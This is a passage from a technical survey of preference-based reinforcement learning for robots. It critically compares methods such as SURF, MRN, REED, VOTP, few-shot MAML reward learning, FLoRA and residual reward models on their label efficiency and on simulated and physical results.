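The method assumes that the teacher would give the same answer after cropping. That fails when the answer depends on a single moment. Suppose a robot arm has to sweep a puck into a hole. In clip A the puck drops in at step 55, and in clip B it stops at the edge of the hole and stays there. A person picks A because of the drop. If every crop length and starting point is equally likely, about 40% of the crops of A end before step 55 and show only a puck on its way to the hole. A is still labelled as better, so the reward model is trained to rate a puck some distance from the hole above one at the edge.

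This problem would mostly not show up in the experiments, because a scripted teacher adds up a dense reward over the whole clip, so removing a few steps rarely reverses its answer. A person may well judge by the outcome instead. Park and colleagues found that both wider and narrower cropping ranges helped, but they tested this on the simulated walker, where one stretch of a steady gait looks much like another and cropping had no decisive moment to remove.

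SURF also tested two other ways of making variants. Multiplying each state by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding random noise to the states made the results worse.

### Results with a scripted teacher

Park and colleagues used a scripted teacher throughout and ran each experiment five times. On six Meta-World tasks, SURF did better than PEBBLE with the same number of queries, and on four of them it matched a learner given the true reward.

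SURF's best-known result is on Window Open, where it succeeded almost every time with 400 queries, against the 2,500 that Lee and colleagues reported for PEBBLE. That is about a sixth as many answers, but SURF's clips were five times as long, so a person would have almost as much to watch (40,000 steps of behaviour against 50,000). Comparing the methods at an equal number of queries is fairer, and SURF still does clearly better, since PEBBLE with 400 queries succeeded only about half the time.

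On the walker, cheetah and quadruped, SURF improved on PEBBLE with budgets of 100 or 1,000 queries, depending on the task. Park and colleagues say that answering this many queries "takes only few human minutes". That is about right for 100 queries, which take 8 minutes at five seconds each, but 1,000 queries take 83 minutes at that rate, or 50 minutes at three seconds each. On a physical robot, waiting between rounds would still take longer than answering the queries, as with PEBBLE.

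In further tests on the walker with 100 queries, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE on their own, and combining them worked best. The same was true on Window Open with 400 queries and Hammer with 10,000. Park and colleagues also tested the walker with 50, 100, 200 and 400 queries, and SURF helped at every level, most at 50 and 100.

Real robots usually depend on cameras, so the tests with images as input are relevant too. SURF again beat PEBBLE on the three walking tasks, and with 200 queries it came close to a learner with the true reward on the walker. However, Park and colleagues cut the weight on pseudo-labels to a tenth for two of the three tasks and trimmed the clips less. They don't explain why, but the pseudo-labels may have been less reliable when the robot worked from images.

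### How a confident mistake reinforces itself

Pseudo-labels come from the reward model they train, so the model can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose the early answers led the reward model to give a walker more reward for a high torso. In one unjudged pair, the first clip shows the walker standing still and the second shows it dipping forward into its first step. The teacher would prefer the second clip. The reward model gives the standing clip 0.1 more per timestep, which adds up to 5 points over 50 timesteps, or 99.3% confidence that the standing clip is better. This passes the lower threshold, and training on the guess widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 6.9, the guess would pass the higher threshold too. Meanwhile, the policy learns to stand still, which adds more standing clips to the store.

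The threshold removes guesses about pairs with similar scores, where the model's prediction is close to 50%. On the walker, thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 worked about equally well, but 0.95 did worse. The threshold doesn't remove wrong guesses that the model makes confidently. A prediction of 99% doesn't mean that 99% of such guesses are right. Because an error-free teacher places no limit on the gap between scores, continued training raises the model's confidence whether or not it generalises correctly.

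New answers from the teacher can correct such a mistake, because the computer recalculates the pseudo-labels at every training step. But SURF uses disagreement sampling to choose which pairs the teacher labels. If all three reward models make the same mistake about a pair, their predictions agree, so SURF is unlikely to choose that pair.

An experiment in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to show this happening. Tung Luu and colleagues at KAIST tested several methods with ten labels and a fixed set of recorded behaviour. On one dataset of a one-legged hopper, training on the ten labels alone gave a score of 36.5, and adding SURF's pseudo-labels reduced it to 9.3. Training with a reward of zero at every step gave 28.0. Luu and colleagues blame inaccurate pseudo-labels. SURF helped elsewhere, raising the average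 success rate on four robot arm tasks from 31% to 51%. The test is harsher than the one SURF was designed for, since the teacher answered no questions after the first ten.

### Meta-Reward-Net: testing the critic against the labels

Later methods looked for other ways to get more from the same labels. Liu, Bai and colleagues noted in *Meta-Reward-Net* that the teacher's answers normally train only the reward model, while the policy learns from the critic's estimates of future reward. Their method, MRN, also uses the labels to check the critic.

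The critic can predict preferences with the same formula as the reward model. MRN replaces each clip's total score with $Q(A)$, the critic's estimate for the first state and action in clip $A$:

$$P_Q(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{Q(A)}}{e^{Q(A)} + e^{Q(B)}}$$

Every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task, the computer copies the critic and trains the copy for one step on the current rewards. It compares the copy's predictions with the teacher's labels, uses the chain rule from calculus to work out how slightly different rewards would have made the copy more accurate, and adjusts the reward model in that direction. The real critic and the policy then train on the adjusted rewards. The reward model also continues to train on the labels as usual.

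This check is mismatched because the teacher judges what happens during the clip, while the critic estimates everything that will follow the clip's first action under the current policy. If two clips of a walker begin with the same stance and action but only one ends in a fall, the critic gives both the same value and predicts 50:50, however clear the teacher's preference is. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) raise a related concern in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, that the method might let the policy bias the reward function it is supposed to follow.

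Liu and colleagues tested MRN with a scripted teacher and ten runs per task. Their budgets included 100 queries for the walker, Button Press and Window Open, 1,000 for Drawer Open and 10,000 for Hammer. MRN beat PEBBLE and SURF, but with so few labels none of the preference methods matched a learner with the true reward. MRN's advantage shrank as the number of labels rose from 100 to 2,000. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more accurate critic, but the evidence is thin. On the walker, the critic's mean squared error was 0.10 for MRN (standard deviation 0.02) and 0.12 for PEBBLE (standard deviation 0.04).

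The same experiments cast some doubt on SURF. Liu and colleagues used the published SURF code and twice as many runs as Park and colleagues had, and found that SURF did about as well as PEBBLE on the three walking tasks.

### REED: learning how the robot moves

REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), the Apple method mentioned earlier, also trains the reward model on unjudged behaviour, but without guessing labels. One part of the network turns each state and action into a list of numbers and learns to predict a similar list for the next state. The stored data always includes the next state, so each prediction can be checked against it. The teacher's labels then train a final layer that turns the numbers into a score.

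This helps because people presumably judge movements by their outcomes. If two different leg movements both tip a walker over, the first part of the network should represent them similarly, so a label on one also affects the score of the other. The prediction task doesn't involve preferences, so errors in the reward model's estimate of what the teacher wants can't reinforce themselves here.

*Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), the first version of the work, tried two forms of the prediction task. One form makes the predicted and actual numbers as similar as possible. It failed on robot arms, where the network represents successive states so similarly that it can score well by copying its input. In the other form, called *contrastive*, the network has to pick the true next state from a set of candidates.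 This worked on arms, but the gains were smaller than on walking robots.

The 2024 paper compares REED with the earlier methods using equal amounts of feedback, an error-free scripted teacher and ten runs. The table shows results for the contrastive form of REED. A score of 1 means the method performed as well as a learner given the true reward. Scores are averaged over all of training, so they depend on how fast a method learns as well as how good its final policy is.

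| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
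| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

(The table leaves out the quadruped because the two versions of the paper disagree. With 50 labels, contrastive REED scores 0.83 in the first and 0.31 in the second.)

The averages over these eight rows are 0.45 for PEBBLE, 0.52 for SURF, 0.38 for RUNE, 0.47 for MRN and 0.62 for REED. SURF's largest gains over PEBBLE come with 50 labels, as Park and colleagues also found, but with 500 labels on the cheetah it does much worse than PEBBLE. MRN and RUNE show little or none of the advantage that their developers reported. Each of these methods has done best in its own developers' experiments, so all the rankings, including this one, deserve some suspicion.

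The table only partly supports Metcalf and colleagues' claim that 50 labels are enough to match existing methods with 500. With 50 labels, REED scores 0.62 on the walker and 0.70 on the cheetah, below PEBBLE's 0.74 and 0.86 with 500. On the cheetah, though, it beats SURF and RUNE with 500 labels each. A person would need about four minutes to answer 50 queries, but neither paper reports a test with people.

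### VOTP: pseudo-labels from a video model

Luu and colleagues returned to pseudo-labels but no longer had the reward model guess them. Their method, VOTP (Video-based Optimal Transport Preference), uses a *video foundation model*, a network that others had trained on a huge collection of videos, in this case of people doing everyday tasks. The network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and clips that look alike get similar lists.

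VOTP then matches unjudged clips to labelled ones by *optimal transport*, which pairs up two sets so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. Here, the difference is between the clips' lists. Every clip has a fixed weight to distribute, so the method can't match all the unjudged clips to the same labelled one.

Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and the computer needs a label for clips C and D. A and B each have a weight of 0.5 to distribute between C and D:

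| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

C mostly matches the preferred clip and D mostly matches the rejected one. The support for "C is better" is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the support for the opposite is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference is 0.15 out of a possible 0.25, which gives a score of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. With more labelled pairs, VOTP adds up the evidence from all of them. It discards pairs whose scores are too close to zero, and the simulated experiments used cut-offs between 0.15 and 0.45.

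These guesses are vulnerable to errors in the video model but not in the reward model. VOTP used ten labels to produce 10,000 pseudo-labels for each walking or hopping dataset and 50,000 for each arm task. Their accuracy ranged from 98.8% on one walker dataset to 67% on Sweep Into, where a network trained on videos of human activity probably produces almost identical representations for two clips of a puck near a hole.

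With ten labels, VOTP's average success rate on four arm tasks was 67.6%, compared with 31.0% for the labels alone and 71.0% for the true reward. The same learning algorithm still averaged 51% with a reward of zero at every step, because the policy learns from recordings that already contain a good deal of successful behaviour. VOTP therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between zero reward and the true reward.

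### VOTP with human teachers

The earlier comparison of scripted and human teachers tested VOTP, which scored an average of 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with human ones. Four participants without a robotics background labelled the arm tasks, and the human labels for the walker and hopper came from an earlier study. The averages mix success rates with scores on a different scale.

On the four arm tasks alone, the averages were almost identical, at 67.6% and 67.2%. The largest drop was on a walker dataset that combines expert and half-trained behaviour. VOTP scored 90.8 there with human labels, compared with 100.7 for a reward of zero, so the labels seem to have been worse than no reward at all, although the scores vary by about 7 points between runs. It isn't clear whether the people judged the gait by a different standard or the video model spread a few unusual answers across thousands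 of pairs.

The last experiment used a physical Sawyer arm, which had to lift a banana or open a drawer using camera images. A person answered 5 queries for the banana and 10 for the drawer. VOTP lifted the banana in 8 of ten attempts and opened the drawer in 7 of ten. Training on the human labels alone succeeded 5 times on each task, and copying the recorded behaviour succeeded twice with the banana and 4 times with the drawer. With ten attempts per task, the difference between 8 and 5 could easily be luck. The answers were also a small part of the human work. Five queries take less than half a minute, but someone first had to steer the arm by keyboard through 40 to 50 attempts at each task, about half of which succeeded.

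## Few-shot preference learning: reward models trained on earlier tasks

SURF and its successors are designed to learn more from the labels for a single task, but they still start each new task with an untrained reward model. Hejna and Sadigh, at Stanford University, reuse what a reward model has learned on earlier tasks. Opening a drawer, closing a window and pressing a button all begin with moving the gripper to an object. A reward model that already scores such movements well should need fewer labels to learn a new task. Hejna and Sadigh call this approach *few-shot* preference learning, where a "shot" is a training example.

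### Finding weights that adapt quickly

The method uses *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (MAML), an existing technique for training a neural network so that it can later learn a new task from little data. Let $\psi$ be the reward model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let $\mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i)$ be the cross-entropy loss on the labels $D_i$ from earlier task $i$. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way.

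The *inner update* adapts the weights to one earlier task:

$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i)$$

The *outer update* then changes the starting weights to reduce the loss that remains after adaptation, summed over the earlier tasks:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\psi_i', D_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the steps. Pre-training repeats the two updates many times, with four tasks in each batch.

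This differs from training one reward model on all the earlier tasks together, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose the loss on task A is $\psi^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and the loss on task B is $4.5(\psi - 10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses and settles at 9. If the new task resembles A, one inner step with $\alpha = 0.1$ moves the weight only from 9 to 8.1 and leaves a loss of 32.8. MAML instead minimises the sum of the losses after the inner step, so it settles at 1, even though the sum before the step is higher there than at 9. From 1, one step on A reduces its loss to 0.4, and one step on B moves the weight to 9.1 and leaves a loss of 3.6. The step on B is much larger because B's loss is so steep.

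On a new task, the robot practises much as it does under PEBBLE, with soft actor-critic, relabelling and disagreement sampling, but without the exploration phase. Unlike in PEBBLE, after each feedback session the computer resets the reward model to the pre-trained weights $\psi$ and adapts it again to all the labels collected so far, using up to 40 inner steps. If the model still mispredicts more than 5% of the labels, the computer switches to ordinary training.

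Hejna and Sadigh tested whether the reset matters by comparing the full method with a version that started from the same pre-trained weights but continued training after each session instead of resetting. That version generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method. MAML trains the weights to be a good starting point for adaptation, but without the reset, the model has moved away from that point by the time later labels arrive because it has spent several sessions fitting early clips.

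### The 1.5 million labels before the first query

The pre-training needs labels too. For the Meta-World experiments, Hejna and Sadigh used ten earlier tasks, with 25 variations of each in which the objects and goals were in different positions. Each variation had 6,000 labelled comparisons, which makes

$$10 \times 25 \times 6{,}000 = 1{,}500{,}000$$

A scripted teacher answered all of the preference queries. A person taking 3 to 5 seconds per query would need 1,250 to 2,080 hours, or up to about a year of full-time work.

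The clips came from controllers that could already do the tasks. For each variation, the simulated arm made 52 attempts: 15 with the right controller, 25 with controllers for other variations of the same task, 10 with a controller for a different task and 2 at random. That makes 13,000 attempts over all 250 variations. So the method assumes that someone has solved ten related tasks and still has either their reward functions or some substitute. As a substitute, Hejna and Sadigh suggest labelling behaviour from a task's own controller as better than behaviour from any other controller, but they didn't test this.

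If earlier projects have left reward functions behind, generating the 1.5 million labels takes only computing time. If people had to provide them, a laboratory would need to teach its robot almost a hundred new tasks before the method saved as many queries as pre-training used. This estimate is based on Hejna and Sadigh's own comparison, in which the method saved an average of about 15,500 queries per task over the six tasks they tested.

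### The twentyfold cut in Meta-World

The six test tasks were new to the reward model. The budgets were 200 queries for Window Close and Door Close, 500 for Door Unlock and Button Press, 1,000 for Drawer Open and 2,500 for Sweep Into. A scripted teacher answered the queries, and over five runs per task the arm succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. Its final performance matched that of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE did not learn a useful policy with the same number of queries. Halving the budget made almost no difference on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into.

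The claimed twentyfold reduction overstates the saving because it uses PEBBLE's largest budgets as the baseline. Compared with unmodified PEBBLE in the RUNE experiments, the few-shot method needs a fifth as many queries to open the drawer and two fifths as many to close the window. It also succeeds somewhat more often and uses clips half as long.

Hejna and Sadigh also tested a simulated cheetah that had to run at 1.5 metres per second. The few-shot method learned this task from about 100 queries, while PEBBLE fell well short with 1,000. The task was about as favourable as a new one can be, because pre-training had covered ten other speeds from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second, in steps of 0.25, including the speeds just below and above the target.

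### Training with a person

The smaller budgets made it practical for a person to answer the queries. Hejna and Sadigh ran trials on four simulated tasks. Two, from the DeepMind Control Suite, involved moving a point (Point Mass) or the tip of a two-jointed arm (Reacher) to a target, with the goal hidden from the robot. The other two were Window Close and Door Close. One expert, who knew both the method and the benchmarks, answered all the queries and trained two policies with the few-shot method and two with PEBBLE on each task.

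| Task | Queries per policy | Time until the last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Point Mass | 36 | about 22 minutes |
| Reacher | 48 | about 28 minutes |
| Window Close | 64 | about 45 minutes |
| Door Close | 100 | about 1 hour |

The times include the training between questions. They also appear to cover all four policies, because the person trained them in parallel on one computer. If so, the person answered 400 queries in the hour for Door Close, or one every nine seconds. Training in parallel lets one policy train while the person answers questions about another, but outside a simulator it would take four robots. On Door Close, each policy trained for 10,000 steps between sessions. At twenty steps a second, one robot would take 83 minutes to complete the 100,000 steps spanned by a policy's ten sessions, and it would need further training after the last answer.

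The few-shot method reached a higher true reward than PEBBLE on Point Mass and Reacher. It also learned to close the window, which PEBBLE never did from the person's answers. The results were less one-sided on Door Close, where PEBBLE made some progress. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because the arm can shut the door by slamming into it. Their reward model favoured grasping the handle first, a behaviour carried over from the earlier tasks that Door Close doesn't require. They say pre-training constrained the reward model too much in this case. Because there were only two runs per method and one expert, these results illustrate the differences between the methods more than they measure them.

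### Pairs that people could not tell apart

The human trials revealed a problem with disagreement sampling that scripted teachers had hidden. The pairs it picked often looked identical to a person.

Suppose two 25-step clips differ only by a slight change in one joint angle. One reward model scores the first clip 0.08 higher per step, another scores the clips equally, and a third scores the first clip 0.08 lower per step. Over 25 steps the differences add up to 2, 0 and −2, so the models give the first clip an 88%, 50% and 12% chance of being preferred. Disagreement sampling ranks the pair as highly informative because these predictions differ so much, but a person watching the clips would be guessing. The method estimates the person's uncertainty from the reward models, which contain no information about what people can see.

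Hejna and Sadigh made three changes from their experiments with a scripted teacher. They let people skip a query instead of guessing, although a skipped query still counted towards the budget. In the two Meta-World trials, they drew the first half of the queries at random. They also trained the policies for longer between feedback sessions, so that each round of queries covered more developed behaviour.

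Pre-training made the questions easier to answer. On the two Meta-World tasks, the expert skipped fewer queries and answered more accurately with the few-shot method than with PEBBLE. Near the end of Window Close, the expert had to choose between a closed window and an open one with the few-shot method, but between two arm positions that were hard to distinguish with PEBBLE. A reward model that already favours touching objects leads the arm to the window sooner, and clips in which the window moves are easy to compare. On Reacher, which has no object to touch, the two methods' questions were about equally hard.

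Later researchers have worked on selecting queries that people can answer, including for a legged robot and a drone.

### Four users and the 75% threshold

In another test on Reacher, three more people who knew about robot learning joined the expert. Each answered 48 queries for a policy trained with the few-shot method and 48 for one trained with PEBBLE. The few-shot method did better for all four.

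Hejna and Sadigh compared each policy's performance with its label accuracy, the share of answers that agreed with the ground-truth reward. The few-shot method performed well until accuracy dropped below 75%, which is about twelve wrong answers in a budget of 48 queries.

A loss of performance at 75% accuracy makes sense, because if a quarter of the answers are wrong at random, each one carries only about 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, and 48 of them carry about as much as nine perfect ones. But that threshold is a rough guide at best, since it rests on a single policy per person and method, on one simple task. Poor learning may also partly cause the low accuracy, because a policy that is learning badly produces clips that are hard to compare.

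### The Franka arm

For the physical test, Hejna and Sadigh used a Franka Panda robot arm and two tasks, moving the hand to a point and pushing a 5 cm block to a spot on the table. The robot had to infer the goal from the labels. A scripted teacher, not a person, supplied 200 labels for each reaching policy and 2,000 for each pushing policy, and all the learning took place in simulation. Pre-training used a further 450,000 labels for reaching (75 goals with 6,000 each) and about 320,000 for pushing (16 goals with 20,000 each). The finished policies then ran on the physical arm, which is called sim-to-real transfer.

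The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the distance from the goal at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if this distance was within the limit in the last column.

| Task and goal (x, y) | Few-shot | PEBBLE | Success limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (0.55, 0.35) | 0.061 ± 0.041 m | 0.105 ± 0.056 m | 0.025 m |
| Reach (0.45, −0.3) | 0.056 ± 0.009 m | 0.129 ± 0.067 m | 0.025 m |
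| Push (0.35, 0.3) | 0.188 ± 0.175 m | 0.280 ± 0.065 m | 0.05 m |
| Push (0.35, −0.3) | 0.056 ± 0.035 m | 0.173 ± 0.097 m | 0.05 m |

The few-shot method came closer than PEBBLE in all four cases, but every mean error was above the limit for success. In reaching, the hand stopped on average more than twice as far from the target as the limit. In the better pushing result, the mean error was 6 mm over the limit, and given the spread, some of those attempts must have succeeded. Hejna and Sadigh report no success rates for the physical robot. They note that this pushing goal was easier for both methods, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table. On the other side, the block ended up almost 19 cm from the target on average, nearly four times its own width.

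The reaching errors are more worrying because the usual difficulties of moving from simulation to reality should have mattered least there. Reaching involves no block and no contact, and the cameras were there to track the block. It seems likely that much of the error came from a reward model that had only roughly located the goal, or from a policy that hadn't fully learned to follow it. Comparisons are also an inefficient way to specify a point. A cube 80 cm on a side contains 32,768 smaller cubes of 2.5 cm, so fifteen perfectly informative yes-or-no answers could in theory identify the right one, yet the reaching policies still missed after training with 200 answers. In practice a person would point at the spot or type in its coordinates. Preferences are more useful when the person cares about how the robot moves, and neither Franka task tested that.

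### New tasks unlike the earlier ones

In all of these tests, the new task was close to the old ones. The robot's states and actions had to be the same across tasks, the Franka goals were new positions among dozens of others, and the Meta-World tasks used the same simulated arm. Hejna and Sadigh expect training a reward model from scratch to work better than adapting an old one when the new task is very different.

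The number of labels from earlier tasks also matters. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, retested the few-shot method with only three earlier tasks (fewer on some benchmarks) and 100 human labels for each, plus 100 on the new task. It performed poorly on every task. The original used 1.5 million labels from earlier tasks, far more than the roughly ten thousand they attribute to it. Their version used about 300, one five-thousandth of the original number, so its poor results are weak evidence about the method at full scale, though they do suggest that a few hundred human labels can't replace the scripted pre-training.

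Wang and colleagues' own method, PrefO2O, uses the same few hundred labels from earlier tasks and no human labels on the new one. It learns a compact numerical description of how two clips differ, then uses optimal transport, as VOTP does, to match unlabelled pairs on the new task to labelled pairs from the old ones. *PEARL*, a 2023 method for the same problem, matched the raw states and actions instead. In simulation, Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O did as well as or better than preference methods trained on scripted labels for the new task, and lost only 5 to 15 percentage points when the earlier labels came from a different robot arm.

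It isn't obvious where the information about the new goal comes from. Labels about drawers can teach a reward model that people like direct approaches and steady contact, but they can't identify which button the person wants pressed. When Wang and colleagues used a single earlier task, the result depended on which task they chose, and they attribute this to how closely it was related to the new one. In a benchmark where nearly every task rewards reaching an object and moving it, a general preference for purposeful contact may help a lot, though it would presumably fail for a person who wanted the drawer left alone.

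A reward model can also learn a preference for the wrong feature and carry it over to later tasks. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. If every query shows a large red box and a small blue one, the answers fit "prefers red" as well as "prefers large", and the robot may later choose a small red box. They ask people for a short reason with each answer and train the model to account for the preference using features related to that reason. People give the same reasons, such as "avoids collisions", on different tasks, so the reward model can reuse them. On a new task, policies trained this way performed up to twice as well as those trained with the comparison methods.

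A written instruction can also supply the missing goal. *ReWiND* (2025) trains a reward model that takes an instruction as input. It uses five demonstrations for each of 20 Meta-World tasks and reports 79% success on unseen tasks without new demonstrations. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model across many tasks and robots, partly on comparisons between whole attempts. A person who can describe the task in a sentence may need comparisons only for the parts that are hard to put into words.

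### Catastrophic reward forgetting

Adapting a reward model with few labels can also destroy what it learned before. In *FLoRA* (2025), a team led by Daniel Marta and Simon Holk of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm calls this *catastrophic reward forgetting*. The team studied a robot that can already do a task and must learn a person's preferred style of doing it.

In the main example, a simulated arm can already close a drawer, and the person wants it to approach from the right. Further training the existing reward model on 200 scripted labels that favoured the right side produced a model that gave high scores only to a narrow range of situations on that side and largely stopped rewarding the rest of the task. An arm trained on this model avoids the left, as requested, but may push against the table instead of the drawer. The new labels were all about the side of approach,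 so they did not preserve the scores for closing the drawer.

Their remedy, FLoRA, borrows *low-rank adaptation* from language models. It freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each hidden layer:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, $W_0$ contains 65,536 weights. $B$ is a 256 × 16 matrix and $A$ is 16 × 256, so together they contain 8,192, an eighth as many. The correction depends on at most 16 independent combinations of the layer's inputs, which makes it less able to fit chance patterns in the new labels. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially gives the same scores as the original. Freezing $W_0$ makes forgetting harder but doesn't rule it out, because a large enough correction can still cancel the effect of the original weights.

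Marta and colleagues compared FLoRA with ordinary further training on six simulated tasks, using a scripted teacher whose labels were wrong about 10% of the time. They tested each task with two label budgets, which ranged from 20 to 100 for walking robots and were 200 and 400 for arms. FLoRA scored higher on the original task in all twelve cases, including 686 against 333 with 100 labels on the walker. It scored higher on the new style in only eight. With 200 labels on the drawer, its style score was −94, against −18 for ordinary training, which suggests that FLoRA sometimes preserves the old task by learning less of the new preference. Mixing the original labels back into training also beat ordinary further training on the original task in eleven of the twelve cases, as one would expect if forgetting was the problem.

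These labels are in addition to those for the original reward model, which took 500 for each walking task, 5,000 for closing the drawer and 20,000 for each button task. The comparison also doesn't test few-shot preference learning directly. Marta and colleagues describe their ordinary training as similar to Hejna and Sadigh's approach, but it started from a model trained on one task, without MAML. The reset after each session should limit forgetting somewhat, since errors can't build up from one session to the next. On Door Close, the few-shot method had the opposite problem and kept too much of what it had learned from the old tasks.

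FLoRA's policies also ran on two physical robots after training in simulation. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot had learned to follow a person and then received 100 scripted labels for staying on one side of them. Over 20 attempts per method, with motion-capture cameras tracking the robot and the person, the results were:

| | FLoRA | SURF | Ordinary further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal position | 65% | 75% | 10% |
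| Needed its built-in collision avoidance | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF reached the goal position in 15 attempts and FLoRA in 13, but SURF nearly walked into the person in 8 attempts, compared with 2 for FLoRA.

The other robot was a Franka arm, trained with 200 scripted labels to close a drawer slowly. Over six attempts, it pushed the drawer 2.6 cm with FLoRA, 1.4 cm with SURF and less than a millimetre with ordinary further training. It also moved slowest with FLoRA. None of the methods closed the drawer, because the real drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one. Marta and colleagues say that answering the queries themselves instead of using scripted labels made no difference on either robot, but they give no figures.

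## Residual reward models: correcting a first guess at the reward

FLoRA freezes a learned reward model and trains a small correction to it. *Residual Reward Models* (Chenyang Cao and colleagues, University of Toronto, 2025, revised 2026) applies a similar idea to tasks that have no learned reward model yet. Before collecting any preferences, an engineer usually knows something about the task, for example that the gripper must get close to the object. The method treats this knowledge as a fixed first guess at the reward and uses preferences only to correct it.

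### A fixed guess plus a learned correction

The reward for a state $s$ and an action $a$ is

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a))$$

Here $r^0$ is the guess, which never changes, and $r'$ is the correction (or *residual*), a neural network that also receives the guess's value as an input. Training fits the correction to the labels by applying the usual cross-entropy loss to the sum of the two terms. The rest of the algorithm is PEBBLE without its exploration phase.

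Suppose an arm has to press a button, and the first guess at the reward is minus the distance in metres between the gripper and the button. In clip A, the gripper hovers 1 cm from the button for all 50 steps, so the clip's total reward is −0.5. In clip B, the gripper starts further away and averages 5 cm from the button, for a total of −2.5, but it holds the button down for the last 20 steps. Based on the guess alone, A has an 88% chance of being preferred. The teacher picks B. After more answers like this, the correction might add 0.2 to every step in which the button is down. B's total would then be 1.5 while A's stayed at −0.5, so B would have an 88% chance of being preferred.

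The arm didn't need labels to learn to approach the button, because the guess already rewarded that. The guess also leads the arm toward the button early in training, which makes the first clips easier to compare, as pre-training did in the few-shot method.

The correction stays between −1 and 1 at every step. This limit takes the place of a statistical assumption that the true reward is probably close to the guess. If the guess varied far more than the correction can, no number of labels could correct it, so the software scales down any guess whose standard deviation is above 1.

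### Three sources for the guess

The Toronto team tried initial guesses at the reward from three sources. The first was a handwritten rule. For the arm tasks, the rule penalised the sum of two distances, from gripper to object and from object to goal. For walking robots, it penalised only a tilted torso, so the reward model had to learn everything about moving forward from the labels.

The second source was the language model GPT-5. The researchers gave it a one-line description of the task and the simulator's source code, asked for a reward function, and kept whichever of five candidates executed best, without further tuning. For the simulated walker, GPT-5's reward function used the right quantities (speed, upright posture and height) but added them up, whereas the benchmark multiplies posture by speed. A walker that stands still therefore collects half of the maximum reward under GPT-5's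 function, compared with a sixth under the benchmark's. The correction has to cancel this incentive to stand still before the robot can learn to walk.

The third source was a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations by *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*. A network learns to tell the demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour, and the robot earns reward for behaviour that looks like a demonstration. This guess took by far the most work to produce. The demonstrations came from a policy already trained on the true reward, and the inference took another million simulator steps, or about 14 hours at twenty steps a second. By then the imitating policy succeeded in every evaluation attempt, so the task was effectively solved before the first query.

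### Why fine-tuning an imitation reward stalled

On Button Press, keeping an imitation reward fixed and adding a correction reached 100% success. The more obvious approach of *fine-tuning*, or continuing to train the same imitation reward network on preferences, stalled at 20%.

The researchers measured the reward model's gradient, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. When they switched from the imitation loss to the preference loss at 400,000 steps, the gradient fell almost to zero and the reward model stopped changing. They attribute this to the switch, because the two losses produce gradients of different sizes and directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because a large disagreement with the labels should normally produce a large gradient. Perhaps the imitation phase had pushed the network's outputs to the flat ends of their range, where changing the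 weights hardly changes the score. Either way, the additive form avoids the problem because the correction is a new network trained with only one loss.

Fine-tuning on preferences can still work. Hejna and Sadigh adapted pre-trained reward models successfully, but they used the preference loss in both phases.

### Results on eight simulated tasks

The main experiments used four Meta-World tasks, two walking tasks and two arm tasks with camera images as input. In Meta-World, a scripted teacher answered 50 queries every 5,000 steps, up to a total of 5,000 queries, or 10,000 for Sweep Into. The budgets were 1,000 queries for the quadruped and 500 for the walker. Each curve averages the middle half of ten runs, which keeps a single outlier from distorting the result but also hides how often training fails.

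All three kinds of guess beat PEBBLE. On the Meta-World tasks, GPT-5's guess did best. The imitation reward did worst, probably because the demonstrations covered only a narrow range of situations. On the quadruped, the imitation reward led to a higher score but more variation between runs, and learning was slower with GPT-5's guess than with the handwritten one. The imitation reward also did best on the image tasks, but only that version had an image-processing network trained during the imitation phase. When the researchers gave the other versions the same network, the handwritten and GPT-5 guesses did better than the imitation reward.

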